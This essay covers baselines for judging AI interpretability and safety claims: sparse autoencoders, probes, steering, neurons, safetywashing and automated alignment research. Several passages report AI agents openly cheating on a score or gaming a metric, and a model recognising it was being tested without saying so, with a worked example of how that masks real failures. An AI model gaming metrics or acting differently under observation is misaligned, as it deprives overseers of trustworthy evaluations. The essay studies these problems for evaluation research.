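Noise limits how accurately any model can forecast, and a simple baseline can come close to that limit. There is no such limit in mathematics, where no simple baseline comes close to proving a hard theorem.

AI systems have now solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, in many cases with proofs that a computer has checked step by step. The usual reasons to doubt an AI result are weak here. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and the baseline is everything mathematicians had tried, often over decades. A lucky attempt also counts, because a proof is valid however many tries it took.

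The proofs are better evidence of this progress than the benchmarks are. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and said the model had already helped to solve open problems. A score that high leaves little room to measure further improvement. Contamination or scoring errors in such a benchmark would not invalidate the proofs.

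Proofs do not show how often a model succeeds, how much each success costs, or how well the model does work that nobody can check automatically. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. A list of solved problems is hard to generalise from for the same reason, unless it also includes the number of failed attempts. Ability in one kind of work also may not carry over to another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

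## Judging claims that a safety method works

Claims about AI safety methods need baselines too. A tool that detects or changes what a language model is doing may look impressive until someone compares it with a simple classifier, a better prompt or a more capable model. The closest parallel to the forecasting dispute involves sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a network's internal activity. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, put a lot of effort into them from 2023. In early 2025, three teams compared them with simple methods.

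### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge usually affects many of these numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(Ax + a), x̂ = Bz + b

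A, B, a and b are learned, and σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on non-zero entries of z. Each entry of z is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for a single concept. A language model then labels each latent after reading passages that activate it. Training needs no labelled examples, so in principle the method can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

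### Detecting known concepts

A linear probe, the obvious low-compute alternative to a sparse autoencoder, detects a concept from a weighted sum of the raw activations, with weights fitted on labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared such probes with classifiers that used only the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page. They expected the latents to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

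For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with the latent-based probes among the candidates and once without. The other candidates were five standard methods with ten settings each. This design tests whether the autoencoder adds anything for someone who already has the usual tools, and a lucky test score cannot affect which method is picked. With plenty of data, they picked a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced, either.

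Validation scores are unreliable when data is mislabelled or shifted, so the team compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression. The latent-based probe did worse on average. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

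An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for latents, but it used only one dataset and combined the raw activations across tokens in a way that suits them badly. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. Latent-based probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the latents came from the whole text. Once the baseline could also learn which tokens to read, the figure fell to 8.7%. These percentages match one, nine and four wins among 46 datasets, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes early gains repeatedly disappearing when the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

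Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which has direct safety value. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different wording. A linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on this shifted test. Probes on a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data well. Probes on up to 50 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar data but worse on shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

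The baseline scored 0.999, so the autoencoder could only tie or lose on this test. Still, a linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ lost 0.048 of AUC on the shifted data but only 0.002 on familiar data, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for generalising. The team also used latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, which probably helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues cut back their research on sparse autoencoders after this and the other negative results, though they still consider the autoencoders useful for some purposes.

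### Steering a model

Researchers also use latents to change a model's behaviour, by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of Google's Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each of four places in the networks. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. *AxBench* also has a detection test, scored by AUC.

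| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the autoencoder on both tests, but it also scored far below prompting on steering. The steering result therefore counts against most methods of this kind, not just autoencoders.

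Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its written label raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure came from bad labels. But 0.917 is weak evidence of insight into the model, because a classifier that counted words without using the activations scored 0.914. A language model wrote the test texts after being asked to include each concept, which presumably made many of them easy to classify from vocabulary alone.

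In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, autoencoders came close to LoRA's steering score when labelled data guided the choice and naming of latents. This large improvement suggests that the original test had set the autoencoders up badly. However, LoRA was not the best baseline in the original results, where prompting scored 45% higher on average. Relying on labelled data also removes the main advantage autoencoders had over probes.

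Steering vectors need testing at the strength people will use. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A direction that looks like "honesty" at one strength could therefore do something else at another. Hewitt recommends relying on strong evaluations rather than assuming each direction has one meaning.

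### Random networks as a control

High interpretability scores may not reflect anything the model has learned. As a control, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and scored the latents in the usual way. The average scores were similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that text is already highly structured. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations, so a latent can respond to one word and get an accurate label. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual averages can't show how many. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network's score with a random network's, much as forecasters need to compare a model's error with that of a naive forecast.

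Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. An autoencoder can easily reconstruct data well with the wrong features. For example, if two features always appear together, one latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the data perfectly but matches neither feature. Developers had long compared autoencoders by reconstruction, so some of the reported progress may have been on a measure that is a poor guide to whether the learned features are meaningful.

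### Individual neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, seemed unreadable. Many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Neurons need no extra training, so they are a natural baseline for an autoencoder, but few comparisons included them. In one 2024 comparison that did, which Kantamneni and colleagues cite, neurons were better than the autoencoder's latents at separating geographic facts.

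In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on interpreting neurons too early. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. They estimate that about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The later audits used better tools and a different model, so the two figures don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90%.

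The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which let a second model tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "boats" would pass even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*, because random passages rarely mention boats. Passages about other boats would be a harder test.

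inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a little-noticed blog post, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needs fell with size in all four families of standard transformers, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. The number of neurons rose, though, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Whether large models are "cleaner" depends on which of the two a person has to read, and someone tracing a computation by hand has to read the number.

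Results from other groups support the same conclusion as Goodfire's. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer, but adds the name "John" for both.

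*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports more modest practical results. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. A linear probe therefore remains the better choice for someone with labelled data. A new autoencoder for use without labelled data should now have to outperform the neurons the model already has.

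### Discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the method is meant to find concepts people did not know to look for, so detecting a known concept is the wrong test. They expect a supervised probe to win when people already know what to look for and have labelled examples.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related objection to the Google DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have won, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks would prefer a test in which people read the labels and remove the latents that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks with shifted data, using a language model to rank the latents. Pruning raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than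 the shift had lowered it.

There is some evidence that latents help with discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions. They doubt that they would have found this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. When they checked, many of the labels were wrong. Using another latent, they discovered that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

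In both of their cases, Kantamneni and colleagues then got the same insight from logistic regression. For the full stops, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. That is a real baseline, but they ran it after they knew what the latent had revealed, and a pattern in a classifier's output is much easier to recognise when you know it is there. A fair test would give different teams the same dataset and the same amount of time, one with an autoencoder and one without, and count what each team found.

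An auditing game comes closer to this. Researchers train a hidden objective into a model, and others try to find it. Autoencoders looked useful in one such game, but Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline. The search runs over the model's training data, so an auditor who has only the model can't use it.

The best evidence that unsupervised tools help with discovery now comes from a method other than sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data. The reply about discovery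 therefore seems right that these tools should be tested on what they help people discover. For sparse autoencoders, the evidence so far is mostly a few useful finds that simpler methods could reproduce afterwards.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve as models become more capable, even without any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of many models a capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Models that know more tend to do better on it. Other benchmarks did not correlate strongly with capability, and on tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe.

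The baseline for a safety method is the score that a model of the same capability would get without it. Suppose models with capability scores of 50 and 70 usually get 60 and 72 on a safety test. The trend is 0.6 points of safety per point of capability, so a new model with a capability score of 80 should get 78. If its developer reports a safety score of 80 with the method, the method deserves credit for 2 points, not for the full 8-point gain over the model that scored 72.

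In AxBench, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, a 50% gain from the same method. If a team tested a new steering method on the larger model and compared it with old results from the smaller one, most of the improvement it reported would come from the difference between the models.

This argument has two limits. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more is still safer to rely on, so a high correlation with capability affects who deserves the credit but is weak evidence about whether users are better off. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark that measured only noise would have no correlation with capability.

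### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general capability. The condition on capability rules out most of the gain a more capable model would get anyway.

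According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. On deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. If the untreated model scored 60 out of 100, the agents' methods would raise its score to 94 and the human researchers' ideas would raise it to 68. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence against simple overfitting.

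The comparison with people is less fair. Twenty-eight researchers contributed ideas, and the human figure is the average result, whereas the agents' figure is for their best ideas after repeated testing. If the results of 28 ideas are normally distributed, the best should be about two standard deviations above the average. The researchers might also have improved their ideas if they had seen the first results, as the agents did. The experiment supports the claim that agents with many trials beat people's first suggestions. It would have to give both sides the same number of trials to show that agents have better ideas. An automatic search over standard training settings, with the same computing budget, would also show how much of the agents' success came from trying many things.

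For a laboratory that wants fewer failures, this distinction may not matter much, since agents make it easy to run many trials. It matters more for problems without a benchmark to improve. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly and sometimes pursued the metric but missed the point of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of code and jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed a wrong impression.

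### Judging research proposals

When there is no benchmark to improve, someone has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and groups of four safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

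The human baseline also depends on how it is measured. The team estimated it at 77% by drawing scores at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures apply only to clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, so there may be little expert consensus for a model to match on typical proposals.

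With 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score 58% on average, so 60% for the best model is weak evidence of any judgment. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If those belong to the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, within a single question, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers it.

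Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Skill at those tasks may therefore not carry over to judging proposals, but the test is too small to rank the models. It may also understate what the models can do. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web.

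### Why safety claims lack a final score

A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be checked against actual demand a day later. If a baseline was weak or a test leaked, later data will expose the problem. Most safety claims are never checked this way. A developer who reports that a model will not deceive its users is making a claim about situations that have not happened yet, and if the model deceives someone successfully, nobody records an error. In TASTE, the closest thing to a correct answer is the judgment of other researchers.

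Rare failures make this worse. If a model has no failures in 10,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). In a product with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. Comparing methods is just as hard. If an old method fails four times in 10,000 tests and a new one fails once, the new method's measured failure rate is 75% lower. But if the two methods were equally good, five failures would still split at least this unevenly 38% of the time.

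A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, a problem that does not arise when forecasting electricity use. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 50% to 90%, its measured failure rate drops from 5% to 1%, while its behaviour in real use stays the same. Comparing a safety method with its baseline therefore requires measuring how often each model recognises the test, as well as how often it fails.

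Collecting more studies helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose ten studies support a safety claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. With independent errors, most of them will be wrong about once in 7,000 cases. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, all ten will be wrong one time in ten. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-written safety research is especially prone to shared errors because the agents share weights and training data. Such research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent intends to mislead them. Human researchers share assumptions too, a point made in the paper's forum version.

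Testing a safety method on deliberately planted flaws is the best available substitute for checking it against real outcomes. In auditing games, the organisers know what they trained into the model, so they can judge whether an auditor's answer is right and compare it with a simple baseline on the same task. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Success on them shows that a method can work, but not how often it would miss flaws that nobody planted.
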